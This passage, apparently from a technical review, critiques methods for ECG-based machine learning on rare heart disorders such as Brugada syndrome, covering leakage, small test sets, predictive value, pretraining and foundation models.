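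Keeping patients separate requires knowing which recordings come from the same person. In PTB-XL, the German collection, 2,930 of the 21,799 ECGs are repeat visits, and patient numbers make it easy to keep them together. The Chinese collection that Altman used has no patient numbers. Altman therefore compared all 142 Wolff-Parkinson-White ECGs with one another and found no pairs with nearly identical beats. Two recordings of one person made years apart might differ enough to escape this check, and Altman did not apply it to the tens of thousands of ECGs without the pattern. Still, the check takes little effort for the few positive cases and is worth doing.

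Inherited disorders add a complication, because relatives share genes and often attend the same clinic. Ilić, Krasić and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics*, advise researchers to put all members of a family into the same part of the data. Otherwise a model may learn the features of one family and seem to recognise the disease in general. If 20 of 80 long QT patients came from one large family with the same mutation, a random 80/20 split would put about 16 of them in the training set and four in the test set. Those four would be easier to recognise than patients from a family the model had never seen. Keeping families together reduces the effective number of cases, and the confidence interval should reflect this.

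Ilić and colleagues also describe leakage through the label. If doctors use a gene test to diagnose a disorder and researchers give a model the test result, the input partly reveals the diagnosis the model is meant to predict. Leakage can also come from timing when models predict future events. One set of models predicted complications in about 23,000 children after heart surgery, with AUCs between 0.89 and 0.97, and relied heavily on how long each child had spent on a ventilator. A long time on a ventilator may be a result of the complication, in which case the prediction would come too late to help. For the same reason, researchers who predict dangerous rhythms from old registry data should use only ECGs recorded before the event.

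### Tuning on the same few cases

If researchers try many versions of a model and report the one that did best on the test patients, its score will be too high, even if no test patient was in the training set.

Suppose 20 versions of a Brugada model all have a true sensitivity of 70%, and researchers test each on 35 cases. Each measured sensitivity would have a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points from chance alone. If the versions made independent errors, the best of the 20 would score about 84% on average, compared with about 71% if each were tested on 3,500 cases. Real versions of a model share many errors, so the best score usually exceeds the true sensitivity by less than this, but the excess grows with the number of versions tried and shrinks with the number of cases.

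Ordinary cross-validation, which rotates the test groups, does not solve the problem if researchers make their choices using all the groups. Altman selected model inputs from thousands of candidate measurements of the ECG's shape, with only 115 cases in the development data. At first, Altman selected the measurements once, using all 115 cases, and then cross-validated the models, so the data in each test group had already influenced the selection. When Altman repeated the selection inside each round, without the test group, the average precision of one model fell from 0.727 to 0.613 and that of another from 0.740 to 0.610, which reversed their ranking. The study's other models had fewer measurements to choose from, so their scores were probably less inflated.

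Nested cross-validation prevents this by keeping every choice away from the patients used for testing. With 100 patients it could work like this:

1. Set aside 20 patients as the outer test group.
2. Divide the other 80 into four groups of 20. Train every version of the model on three of the groups and score it on the fourth, rotating until each group has had a turn.
3. Pick the version with the best average score, retrain it on all 80 patients, and test it once on the 20 set aside.
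4. Repeat the whole process four more times with a different outer group, and average the five results.

The average score from nested cross-validation estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of model version. Researchers may choose a different version in each of the five rounds, so the average isn't the score of one particular model. Nested cross-validation also takes far more computing, because researchers have to train every version many times. It cannot correct for a researcher who reads the final result, changes the method and runs everything again. It also doesn't add cases, so the confidence interval stays as wide.

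A simpler safeguard is an untouched test set. Altman kept 14 test cases aside and used them once. The average precision was 0.595 on these cases, compared with 0.717 in cross-validation. Some of the drop may reflect the inflation from selecting measurements, but with 14 cases it could equally be chance. Altman's small network that learned from the raw signal did best on the test cases, but Altman did not choose it because it had done worse on the 115 development cases and the intervals on the test set all overlapped.

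Casella and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity at an optimised threshold. Such figures are fair only if the threshold was chosen using data from patients outside the test group.

### Positive predictive value

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, follows from the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

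The Zhongshan network pretrained on labelled ECGs had a sensitivity of 0.857 and a specificity of 0.989. Saleh and colleagues imagine using such a model in a clinic where 25% of the referred patients have Brugada syndrome. True positives would then make up 0.857 × 0.25, or 0.214, of the referred patients, and false positives 0.011 × 0.75, or 0.008. The positive predictive value would be 0.214/0.222, or about 96%.

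In a screening programme for the general population, where perhaps 1 person in 5,000 has the syndrome, the same model would have a positive predictive value of about 1.5%. Its accuracy is the same in both settings, but screening involves 4,999 healthy people for every patient, and the model would wrongly flag 1.1% of them, or about 55 people.

| Setting | People tested | With the syndrome | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
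|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, 1.1% of non-cases flagged | 1,000 | 250 | 214 | 8 | 96% |
| Clinic, 20% of non-cases flagged | 1,000 | 250 | 214 | 150 | 59% |
| Screening, 1.1% of non-cases flagged | 1,000,000 | 200 | 171 | about 11,000 | 1.5% |

The middle row uses the same network's false-alarm rate on the Vanderbilt mimics. People without the syndrome at a Brugada clinic would probably be harder to classify than the non-cases at Zhongshan, because doctors refer them for something suspicious in their ECG or history. The false-alarm rate in a clinic is unknown, but if it rises from 1.1% to 20%, the positive predictive value falls from 96% to 59%, and up to about two in five flagged patients would not have the syndrome.

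Such a model could still be useful in a specialist clinic, where a flag would prompt an expert to read the ECG or order more tests. A flag should not be treated as a diagnosis. The model also cannot rule out Brugada syndrome, because it would miss 36 of the 250 patients, and roughly 1 in 22 of the people it left unflagged would have the syndrome.

Screening the general population would do more harm. The obvious next step after the model flags someone is a drug test. If doctors gave it to all 11,000 people with a false alarm, 220 to 440 of them would test positive, based on the 2 to 4% rate that the European guidelines give for healthy people. That is more than the 171 true cases the model found, and some of the people with false alarms might get a defibrillator they did not need.

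Improving sensitivity would barely help. Even if the model caught all 200 cases, the positive predictive value would be 1.8%. For half of the flags to be right at a prevalence of 1 in 5,000, specificity would have to reach about 99.98%. Showing that a model had reached it would require testing roughly 17,500 people without the syndrome and finding no false alarms, because the upper end of a 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 3/n when there are none among n people.

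Saleh and colleagues suggest using their models for patients with suspected Brugada syndrome, including those who wear a 12-lead monitor for 24 hours. The chance of disease is high in this group, but a heart beats about 100,000 times a day, and the published specificity seems to be calculated per beat. If so, a false-positive rate of 1.1% would produce about 1,100 false alarms a day in a person without the syndrome. Software could respond only to long runs of flagged beats, but researchers would then have to measure the accuracy of that rule.

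Very high specificity is possible for some patterns. Altman's model raised three false alarms on the 6,699 test ECGs without the Wolff-Parkinson-White pattern, so 8 of its 11 flags were correct even though only about 1 ECG in 480 showed the pattern, but it missed 6 of the 14 cases.

### What systematic reviews found

The weaknesses described above are common across ECG research, including work on frequent conditions with plenty of data. Elhussain, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction*, reviewed 108 studies published up to May 2026. They used PROBAST, a standard set of questions for judging whether a study's methods are likely to distort its results, and rated 12 studies at low risk of bias and 37 at high risk. The high-risk ratings were usually due to a lack of external testing, overfitting,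 unclear separation of training and test data, and poor handling of rare categories. Studies that used well-known public datasets often reported accuracy above 95%, while large clinical studies and those with external tests usually reported lower accuracy.

The count of 37 high-risk studies may be too low. Elhussain and colleagues grouped the other 59 as moderate or unclassifiable risk, although PROBAST's only ratings are low, high and unclear. They also searched only two medical databases, so they may have missed engineering papers, many of which rely on the same few public datasets.

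*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Prediction of Sudden Cardiac Death* (Mrak, Naji and Dinevski, 2026) found 20 studies up to February 2026 that used ECGs to predict sudden death or dangerous ventricular rhythms. Five tested their models on external data, and three checked whether the predicted risks matched the observed ones. The reviewers rated 13 of the 20 at high risk of bias and concluded that the evidence was useful mainly for generating hypotheses.

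Some of the best scores in the review by Mrak and colleagues came from the smallest datasets. One study reported 99.59% accuracy on a dataset of 46, and another reported an AUC of 0.94 on a dataset of 20. No whole number out of 46 gives 99.59%, so the first study must have counted pieces of recordings. The review's only study devoted to Brugada syndrome followed 157 patients and reached an AUC of 0.80. The review also describes a network trained on about 250,000 portable recordings, which predicted sustained ventricular tachycardia within 13 days with an AUC of 0.96 but an average precision of only 0.30. Dangerous rhythms are so rare that even a model that ranks cases very well raises many false alarms.

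*Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiography for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy in Athletes* (De Medeiros Quirino, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of models that detect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle that can cause sudden death. The models had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95 in hospital patients, but a screen of 721 records found only one published report with results in athletes. It covered 845 athletes, of whom 99 had a heart ultrasound and one was found to have the disease. With one case, a measured sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%. The specificity is also uncertain, because nobody knows whether any of the 746 athletes without an ultrasound had the disease.

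External test sets for rare disorders often have the same shortage of cases. Altman ran the finished Wolff-Parkinson-White model on 10,344 ECGs from a third collection, from the US state of Georgia. The model gave one of its two highest scores to only nine of them, all wrongly, so its false-alarm rate stayed low. But only two of the ECGs showed the pattern, too few to measure sensitivity, and the model gave one of them its lowest score.

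### Guides for reporting and appraisal

Methodologists have written guides to make these faults easier to spot. In 2015 they published TRIPOD, a checklist of 22 items that authors should report about any model that predicts a diagnosis or an outcome. Reviews had shown that authors often left out the information readers needed to judge a model, according to *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*, which set out plans for a version covering machine learning. Collins, Moons and colleagues published that version, which has 27 items, in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024). Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should justify the number of participants, explain how they divided the data and tuned the model, give confidence intervals with their results, and describe how the test patients differ from the training patients.

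TRIPOD+AI covers reporting, and a clearly reported study can still have a serious flaw. Chen and colleagues explained exactly how they split the recordings from 29 children, but the split still makes the 96% accuracy unreliable. PROBAST+AI, the updated version of the tool that the reviewers above used, is for judging the methods. Ilić and colleagues describe it as having 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. Both sets cover the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis, and both address throughout whether the model treats groups of patients fairly.

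Most small studies of rare rhythm disorders would have too few patients to do well on the analysis questions in appraisal tools. These tools are more useful for separating faults that researchers could have avoided, such as splitting the data by window, from those that are unavoidable when a disease is rare.

### What a pilot study may claim

Researchers studying rare disorders can reasonably defend small studies. If they had to wait for 340 cases before testing an idea, most ideas would go untested, and hospitals are unlikely to share patients' records for a method nobody has tried. A small study can show that a signal exists, expose problems in the recordings, and show how much results vary, which helps in planning a larger study.

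An and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, state that the sensitivity is too low for clinical screening, and call for external tests. Their AUC of 0.867 has a 95% interval of about 0.81 to 0.92 by a standard approximation, far above the 0.5 of guessing. This supports their modest claim well, because it shows that the network can separate Brugada ECGs from controls in that hospital's archive. Saleh and colleagues likewise present their models as a comparison of training methods, not as tools for doctors. They could measure the differences between versions more precisely than a conventional split would have allowed because they tested on three-quarters of their patients.

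A pilot study can show that a method works better than chance on patients like those it included, provided that no patient or family appears in both the training and test data and the researchers did not use the test cases to make their modelling choices. It can show that one method is better than another only when the difference in their performance is larger than the uncertainty in that difference. It cannot establish what sensitivity another hospital should expect, and a high score does not mean that a model is ready for use.

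Problems often start when other researchers reuse a score without its uncertainty. A well-known study of PTB-XL trained a single network on 71 diagnoses and reported an AUC of 0.855 for one of them, the Wolff-Parkinson-White pattern. A later study used this figure as a baseline to beat. Altman traced it to its source and found that it came from eight cases and had no confidence interval. By the same approximation as above, eight cases would give a range from about 0.69 to nearly 1. Altman's own model scored 0.950 on 14 cases, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.00, and Altman does not claim that it is better.

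## Learning from common conditions first

A Brugada ECG and a normal one are mostly alike. Both contain P waves, QRS complexes and T waves, and both drift as the patient breathes. A network that starts from random weights has to learn these shared features and the sign of the disease from the same 44 patients. With pretraining, also called transfer learning, the network first learns general features from a large set of ECGs that hospitals already hold, and the rare cases are needed only to adjust it.

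### Freezing and fine-tuning

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on a large set of ECGs, for a task with plenty of examples.
2. Discard its output layer and keep the rest, the encoder, which turns each ECG into a list of numbers describing it.
3. Attach a new output layer, with random weights, for the rare disorder.
4. Freeze most of the encoder's weights so that training cannot change them, and train the new layer and the last few encoder layers on the rare cases.

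Freezing leaves fewer weights to fit from the rare cases, which makes overfitting less likely. But many pretrained ECG networks describe a recording with 768 numbers, so even a single output layer on a fully frozen encoder has 769 weights to fit. The regression formula of Riley and colleagues, with the same optimistic R² of 0.5 as before, gives a required sample size of about 9,500 people. Researchers therefore still need other safeguards, such as stopping training early.

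### Right bundle branch block before Brugada syndrome

Because right bundle branch block is a common mimic of the Brugada pattern, a network trained to recognise it may already respond to the relevant parts of the trace. Liu and colleagues tried pretraining on right bundle branch block in 2022, with 138 Brugada ECGs. Saleh and colleagues then compared this with other kinds of pretraining on their 44 Brugada patients. They trained a network to separate 9,824 ECGs with right bundle branch block from 9,648 normal ones, each from a different patient at Zhongshan Hospital. They then froze eight of the network's ten blocks of layers and fine-tuned the rest on the small Brugada training set.

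Accuracy on the held-back patients rose from 92.2% to 95.4% and sensitivity from 0.762 to 0.857, with no loss of specificity. In a clinic with 250 Brugada patients, the higher sensitivity would cut missed cases from about 60 to 36.

Pretraining on PTB-XL, the German collection, brought almost no gain in accuracy or sensitivity. There the network learned to sort ECGs into five broad classes, such as heart attack and conduction disturbance. Saleh and colleagues suggest that the Zhongshan pretraining worked better because its recordings resembled the Brugada set more closely and because it focused on the most important mimic. The resemblance alone does not seem to have been enough, since pretraining on the same Zhongshan recordings without the labels gave slightly lower accuracy than no pretraining. They did not try pretraining on right bundle branch block from a different hospital, which would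 show whether the labels help without the resemblance.

The published interval for the gain in accuracy, 2.7 to 3.8 percentage points, is too narrow because, like the sensitivity interval discussed earlier, it comes from resampling heartbeats instead of patients. With about 13 beats per patient, the margin could be up to 3.7 times as wide, which would give an interval of about 1 to 5 points. The gain would probably remain positive if patients were resampled, but its size is much less certain than the published interval suggests.

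The benefit of pretraining also depended on how scarce the data were, and it almost disappeared once the training set held about 141 Brugada patients. Saleh and colleagues conclude that pretraining is not worth the extra computing when labelled data are adequate. That is reasonable for patients at the same hospital but less clear for patients elsewhere, because a test on which the original network scores almost perfectly can show little improvement.

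### Dangerous rhythms, with 20 people in the test

Pretraining can also help when the first task is less like the second. Monachino, Zanchi and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming data scarcity in life-threatening arrhythmia detection through transfer learning*, wanted to detect ventricular fibrillation and similar rhythms from a single lead, for a sensor vest worn by people with inherited rhythm disorders. They pretrained a network to name ordinary rhythms in 72,850 short ECGs, none of which showed a dangerous rhythm. They then fine-tuned it with 102 longer recordings from three public databases. (The paper's headline figure of 72,952 is the sum of the two.)

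Only 67 of the 102 recordings were used for training. Another 15 were used to choose settings, and the remaining 20, each from a different person, were used for testing. The network labelled each 1.28-second segment of a recording as dangerous or not.

| Training | Sensitivity (mean ± standard deviation) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 85.8% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |
| Pretrained, nothing frozen | 90.3% ± 4.0 | 99.0% |
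| Pretrained, first 3 of 16 blocks frozen | 92.7% ± 3.4 | 99.5% |

The standard deviations come from ten runs with different random starting weights, and they are good evidence that pretraining made the result depend less on luck in training. But all ten runs used the same 20 people for testing, so the standard deviations don't measure the largest uncertainty, which is how the network would perform on 20 other people. The test contained about 31 minutes of dangerous rhythm. Perhaps a dozen people supplied most of those minutes, because nearly half of the 20 probably came from a general collection whose patients were not chosen for such rhythms.

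Performance stayed steady when Monachino and colleagues froze up to 13 blocks, but specificity dropped sharply when they froze more. They explain that the early layers had learned features useful for any ECG, while the later ones needed to adapt to a different task. Saleh and colleagues froze a larger share of their network, which is easier to justify when the first task is recognising a condition that resembles the target disease.

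### Pretraining without labels

Hospitals have many more ECGs than reliable labels for them. Self-supervised pretraining needs only the recordings, because it trains the network on a task whose answers a program can compute from the signal.

In contrastive learning, the program makes two altered copies of each ECG, for example by adding noise or a drifting baseline. The network turns every copy into a list of numbers, and the loss falls when the lists for two copies of the same ECG are similar and the lists for different ECGs are not. A method called SimCLR calculates the loss for one copy as

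loss = −ln( exp(s / τ) / Σ exp(sₖ / τ) )

- s is the similarity between the copy and its twin, on a scale from −1 to 1.
- The sum runs over the similarities sₖ between the copy and every other copy in the batch, including the twin.
- τ is the temperature, a constant that sets how heavily the loss penalises close rivals. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extreme Few‐Shot ECG Classification via Self‐Supervised Contrastive Pretraining*, set it to 0.1.

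Suppose a copy has a similarity of 0.9 with its twin, and of 0.5 and 0.2 with two copies of other ECGs. The loss is then about 0.02. If the similarity with the twin were only 0.6, the loss would be 0.33, and training would push the twins closer together and the other copies away.

MoCo (momentum contrast) uses the same principle but compares each ECG with a running store of earlier ones, so it needs less memory for each batch.

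Contrastive learning has two drawbacks for a disorder like Brugada syndrome. It trains the network to separate any two different recordings, even if both come from Brugada patients. It also trains the network to ignore whatever the alterations change, so learning to ignore a drifting baseline may make it ignore a raised ST segment too. Saleh and colleagues tested each alteration separately and found that some realistic ones made the later Brugada model worse because they removed details of waveform shape that matter for the diagnosis.

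They ran both methods on three sets of ECGs without labels, from Hammersmith, PTB-XL and Zhongshan. The table compares the results with those above, leaving out the versions also trained on artificial beats.

| Pretraining | Accuracy | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0.762 | 0.962 |
| Labelled, Zhongshan | 95.4% | 0.857 | 0.981 |
| Labelled, PTB-XL | 92.4% | 0.770 | 0.971 |
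| SimCLR, Hammersmith | 93.2% | 0.815 | 0.970 |
| SimCLR, PTB-XL | 92.7% | 0.822 | 0.957 |
| SimCLR, Zhongshan | 91.2% | 0.709 | 0.950 |
| MoCo, Hammersmith | 91.2% | 0.775 | 0.949 |
| MoCo, PTB-XL | 90.5% | 0.710 | 0.940 |
| MoCo, Zhongshan | 90.0% | 0.713 | 0.955 |

SimCLR improved accuracy slightly on two of the three sets, and MoCo lowered it on all three. Pretraining on the Hammersmith recordings gave the best self-supervised accuracy, probably because they include the Brugada pattern. But that network wrongly flagged 339 of the 611 Vanderbilt mimics, compared with 157 for the network without pretraining and 30 for the SimCLR network pretrained on the larger and more varied PTB-XL. The Hammersmith patients all had Brugada syndrome, so the network could not learn from them how other heart conditions look.

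### VICReg and missed cases in New York

Another self-supervised method, VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularisation), does without the comparison between different ECGs. It also makes two altered copies of each recording, and its loss has three parts:

loss = λ × invariance + μ × variance + ν × covariance

The constants λ, μ and ν set the weight of each part. The invariance part measures the distance between the lists for two copies of the same ECG. A network could reduce it to zero by giving every ECG the same list, which would be useless. The variance part prevents this by penalising any number in the list that varies too little across a batch of ECGs. The covariance part penalises numbers that rise and fall together, so that the list does not record the same feature several times.

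Ronan, Tarabanis and colleagues at New York University pretrained a network on ECGs from about 1.1 million patients (*Self-supervised VICReg pre-training for Brugada ECG detection*, 2025). For fine-tuning and testing, they collected every patient whose ECG label mentioned Brugada, and a specialist reviewed the recordings. The 123 patients with a type 1 pattern were the cases, and the other 214 were the non-cases. This made the test harder than one against normal ECGs, and closer to clinical practice, because something in each non-case recording had already prompted the label.

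The pretrained network had an AUC of 0.88, against 0.76 for the same kind of network trained from scratch. Its sensitivity was 0.61, against 0.33. The printed specificities, 0.80 and 0.70, appear to be a mistake, since they are identical to the negative predictive values. Calculated from the paper's other figures, the specificities are about 0.89 and 0.91, so pretraining nearly doubled the share of cases found with only slightly more false alarms.

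The test set was a quarter of the patients, or about 31 cases and 53 non-cases. By the approximation used earlier for small test sets, the interval for the AUC would be about 0.80 to 0.96 with pretraining and 0.65 to 0.87 without. These intervals overlap, and Ronan and colleagues report neither intervals nor a test of the difference. The comparison network was also a weak baseline, because its training was so unstable that they kept only the runs with an AUC of at least 0.85 on both the training and the validation patients. A smaller network, or one with more of its weights fixed, might have narrowed the gap. All the patients came from one hospital system.

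Ronan and colleagues then applied the pretrained network to about 121,000 patients whose ECGs had never carried a Brugada label. Three specialists confirmed a type 1 pattern in 34 of them. This is the study's most practical result because it found people the hospital had missed. The paper does not report how many flagged ECGs the specialists had to read. At a specificity of 0.89 the network would flag some 13,000 patients, so the researchers must have either used a much stricter threshold or had only the highest scores checked.

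During pretraining, Ronan and colleagues multiplied each ECG by a random factor, which trains the network to ignore the absolute voltage that the type 1 definition relies on. Fine-tuning may restore some of that information. Comparing models pretrained with and without this scaling would show whether it matters.

### Foundation models and label efficiency

Foundation models extend this approach. Researchers pretrain one large network on hundreds of thousands or millions of ECGs, and others adapt it to the diagnosis they need. A hospital with 50 cases of a rare disorder could then start from a network trained on ten million recordings.

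The models vary a great deal in quality. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) compared eight of them with a strong network trained from scratch for each of 26 tasks. In reading adult ECGs, three of the eight often beat the network trained from scratch, and four generally failed to. Model size did not predict performance. HuBERT-ECG, with 97 million weights and 9.1 million pretraining recordings, was among the four that generally failed to beat the network trained from scratch, while ECG-CPC, with under 4 million weights, did best in five of the seven categories of task.

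Al-Masud and colleagues also measured how many fewer labelled examples a pretrained network needs to match one trained from scratch. They report a 3.3- to 9-fold reduction, but these are the best results for ECGFounder and ECG-JEPA respectively, two of the three models they measured. Across training sets of 250 to 1,000 ECGs, ECG-JEPA needed 11% to 42% of the labels and ECGFounder needed 30% to 62%, so the reduction ranged from 1.6- to 9-fold. Pretraining helped throughout, but at the lower end the benefit would be like having 70 Brugada patients instead of 44.

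Some of a pretrained network's performance does not come from pretraining. Lewis, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-ECG-FM*, tested foundation models on 98 diagnoses by freezing each encoder and training one output layer. An untrained encoder with random weights reached a mean AUC of 0.836, because even random filters preserve some information about the signal. The best model, their own, reached 0.936. An AUC of 0.85 from a frozen foundation model is therefore little evidence that pretraining helped, unless the paper also reports the result for an untrained encoder.

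Lewis and colleagues also repeated the comparison with only 1% of the training labels. On the rhythm diagnoses in PTB-XL, the best model had an AUC of 0.898. On wave-shape findings, the best AUC was 0.690, and the untrained encoder scored 0.569. The Brugada pattern is a wave-shape finding, so the lower result is probably the better guide to how well these models would detect it.

### Artificial scarcity and real rare diseases

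Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments on common conditions, where researchers simulated scarcity by hiding most of the labels. The test set stays large, so they can measure differences between methods, and they can vary the number of examples while holding everything else constant.

Zeng and colleagues trained a network on only 70 labelled ECGs, 14 for each of five common rhythms, and compared training from scratch with SimCLR pretraining on 16,304 unlabelled ECGs from the same collection. Two of the three runs from scratch failed, with no improvement after the first pass through the data. None of the three pretrained runs failed. Monachino and colleagues also found that pretraining reduced the differences between runs, which matters for anyone who can train a model only a few times.

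The pretrained network was still of no practical use. Its macro-F1, a score that gives each rhythm equal weight, was 0.192, and it was right 33% of the time. A program that always answered "normal rhythm" would have had a macro-F1 of about 0.18 and been right about 80% of the time. Training from scratch on 300 ECGs gave a macro-F1 of about 0.30.

These experiments may apply less well to truly rare disorders, mainly because hiding the labels for a common condition does not remove it from the pretraining data. A network pretrained on a million unlabelled ECGs has processed recordings from tens of thousands of patients with atrial fibrillation and can learn the shape of that rhythm before it receives any labels. The same data may include only a few hundred people with Brugada syndrome, most of whom did not show the pattern when they were recorded.

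The problem is greater when pretraining uses doctors' reports. In *CardioLoom*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on 2.78 million ECGs from Zhongshan Hospital, each paired with its written report, and tested it on 45 routine ECG diagnoses. With labels from 10% of the training patients, its average precision was 0.559, slightly better than the 0.549 of a network trained from scratch on all the labels. With labels from 1% of patients, the pretrained network scored 0.420 and one trained from scratch scored 0.206. But routine reports name routine diagnoses, so the network had already seen a form of the withheld labels during pretraining. Even 1% of this hospital's training data is about 5,000 ECGs.

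A random 1% of patients with a common condition includes most of the condition's variety. Patients with a rare disorder come from a few clinics and sometimes a few families, and specialists may disagree about their diagnoses. Saleh and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting with a truly rare disorder and further reducing the number of patients, although all their patients came from one hospital.

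Yu and colleagues also ran the more direct test, on five uncommon heart diseases. These included cardiac amyloidosis, in which deposits of misfolded protein stiffen the heart, and arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy, one of the four disorders described at the start. Among 108,173 test ECGs, amyloidosis accounted for 115, from 11 patients, and arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy for four, from three patients.

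CardioLoom's advantage over other foundation models disappeared. Its average precision across the five diseases was 0.020, compared with 0.022 and 0.021 for two of the others. All three beat the network trained from scratch, which scored 0.008, so pretraining helped, although that baseline was very low.

Yu and colleagues set a threshold intended to give 99% specificity for amyloidosis. The network correctly flagged 57 of the 115 amyloidosis ECGs and wrongly flagged 1,220 others, for a positive predictive value of 4.5%. Its sensitivity was 49.6%, with an interval from 22% to 75%. The interval would have been about 40% to 59% if each of the 115 ECGs had come from a different person. Yu and colleagues advise against using the model to screen the general population.

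### Learning what normal ECGs look like

If a disorder is too rare for a network to learn directly, the network might instead learn normal ECGs thoroughly and detect whatever differs from them. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used this principle for pretraining in *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis*. Their method hides parts of an ECG, and the network fills them in from the rest, both over the whole ten seconds and within single heartbeats. The network also predicts the patient's age, sex and basic measurements such as heart rate. Because it has been trained on normal ECGs, it restores normal stretches well and abnormal ones badly, so large errors show where an ECG is unusual. Huang and colleagues then trained the network to name the abnormality.

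The study used 1,089,367 ECGs from a Shanghai hospital, labelled with 116 types of finding, 43 of which occurred fewer than 400 times. All the methods below used the same classifier.

| Pretraining | AUC, common findings | AUC, rare findings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.940 | 0.858 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.937 | 0.886 |
| MoCo | 0.964 | 0.808 |
| Anomaly detection, then a classifier | 0.962 | 0.914 |
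| Anomaly detection and classifier trained together | 0.969 | 0.947 |

MoCo improved performance on common findings but worsened it on rare ones. Common findings made up 97% of the test ECGs, so anyone judging MoCo by overall accuracy on this collection could easily have missed the harm. Its poor performance on the rare findings agrees with the Brugada results of Saleh and colleagues.

The advantage of the anomaly method is plausible but less certain than the table suggests. The rare test set had 386 ECGs for 43 findings, about nine each, and the stated margins on the AUCs are ±0.11 without pretraining and ±0.07 for the best version. On 1,385 unusual ECGs from another Shanghai hospital, the best version scored 0.854 and the network without pretraining 0.773, so the gain carried over to other patients. The rare findings include sinus pause (a brief stop in the heartbeat) and a heart on the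 right side of the chest, which are visible on the recording. The method is less useful for CPVT or concealed long QT syndrome, where the resting ECG may contain no anomaly.

### Pretrained networks at other hospitals

A model pretrained on millions of recordings may still perform worse at other hospitals. Yu and colleagues set a threshold for detecting a weakly pumping heart at Zhongshan Hospital, where sensitivity was 68%. With the same threshold, sensitivity was 50% at another Shanghai hospital and 44% at one in Boston.

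The 2025 PhysioNet competition on Chagas disease allows a wider comparison, because several teams started from pretrained networks and the organisers tested all of them on the same hidden Brazilian recordings. Van Santvliet, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) won with the network described in *Detecting Chagas Disease Using a Vision Transformer-based ECG Foundation Model*. They pretrained a transformer, a design that weighs every part of the input against every other part, on 400,365 ECGs by hiding 75% of each recording and training the network to reconstruct the hidden part. They then trained only the new output layers briefly, followed by the whole network at a lower learning rate.

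In *Fine-Tuning a Pretrained ECG Foundation Model for Chagas Disease Detection*, Long, Gu and colleagues started from ECGFounder, a model pretrained on over ten million recordings. They froze it completely, trained a small classifier on its output and the patient's age and sex, and came 38th of 41.

Other teams did better with a frozen encoder, although freezing is an obvious possible cause of the weaker result. Nguyen, Smithwick and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Foundational ECG Models to Detect Chagas Disease*, also trained a small classifier on a frozen model. Kim (2025), in *Vector Signals from the Heart*, trained just one layer. Two further teams fine-tuned their networks. Stenhede and Ranjbar (2026) had pretrained theirs to predict blood test results from the ECG, and a team from Utrecht described its entry in *Transfer Learning and Soft Labels Enable Robust ECG-Based Detection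 of Chagas Disease* (2025).

| Team | Encoder | Cross-validation or internal score | Hidden validation | Hidden test | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Santvliet and colleagues | Fine-tuned | 0.490 | 0.445 | 0.323 | 1st |
| Stenhede and Ranjbar | Fine-tuned | – | – | 0.269 | 5th |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Frozen | 0.425 | 0.323 | 0.245 | 8th |
| Kim | Frozen | 0.406 | 0.306 | 0.217 | 18th |
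| Utrecht | Fine-tuned | – | – | 0.192 | 27th |
| Long and colleagues | Frozen | 0.353 | – | 0.108 | 38th |

Long and colleagues blame a shortcut, having concluded that their classifier had learned to recognise Brazilian recordings instead of Chagas disease. When they plotted the encoder's output, the German controls formed a cluster apart from all the Brazilian recordings. The team's early abstract, *Fine-tuning a Pretrained ECG Foundation Model for Chagas Disease Detection*, fits this account. They had then trained only on the reliably labelled recordings, where every case was Brazilian and every control German, and they reported a score of 0.988 on the hidden validation set and first place among 71 teams. That validation set probably resembled the training data. The explanation fits their final paper less well, because the version with the best cross-validation score left out the German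 recordings.

Ordinary benchmarks would have predicted the results of this competition poorly. In Al-Masud and colleagues' benchmark, ECGFounder and ECG-JEPA, which Kim used, were among the best models at reading adult ECGs, and Nguyen and colleagues' model came fourth. The reconstruction method behind the winning entry generally did no better than a network trained from scratch. The order in the competition was the reverse. One possible reason is that the benchmark's test patients came from the same sources as its training patients, while the competition's did not, though the teams also differed in many other ways.

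The evidence on freezing is mixed for a similar reason. Fine-tuning the whole network raised the winners' cross-validation score from 0.381 to 0.490, and Kim's from 0.406 to 0.497. But on the hidden validation set, Kim's fully fine-tuned network scored 0.262, below the frozen one's 0.306. Full fine-tuning can help a network learn both the disease and the quirks of the training hospitals.

Van Santvliet and colleagues took steps against such quirks in the data, which may be why full fine-tuning worked well for them. Mains electricity leaves a faint hum in an ECG, at 60 cycles a second in Brazil and 50 in Germany, so they added artificial hum at about one of these frequencies to half of the training samples. They also softened the unreliable self-reported labels, using 0.8 for a reported infection and 0.2 for none. These and a few other changes raised their score on the hidden validation data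 from 0.395 to 0.445, while the score on the training data rose by about half as much. They did not submit a frozen version with the same precautions, so it is unknown how much the fine-tuning itself contributed on hidden data.

The choice of recordings for fine-tuning could matter more than the choice of model. Nguyen and colleagues left out CODE-15%, the large Brazilian set with self-reported labels, and used only the reliably labelled cases and controls. Their internal score rose to 0.534, but their score on the hidden validation set fell from 0.323 to 0.081.

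## Artificial recordings

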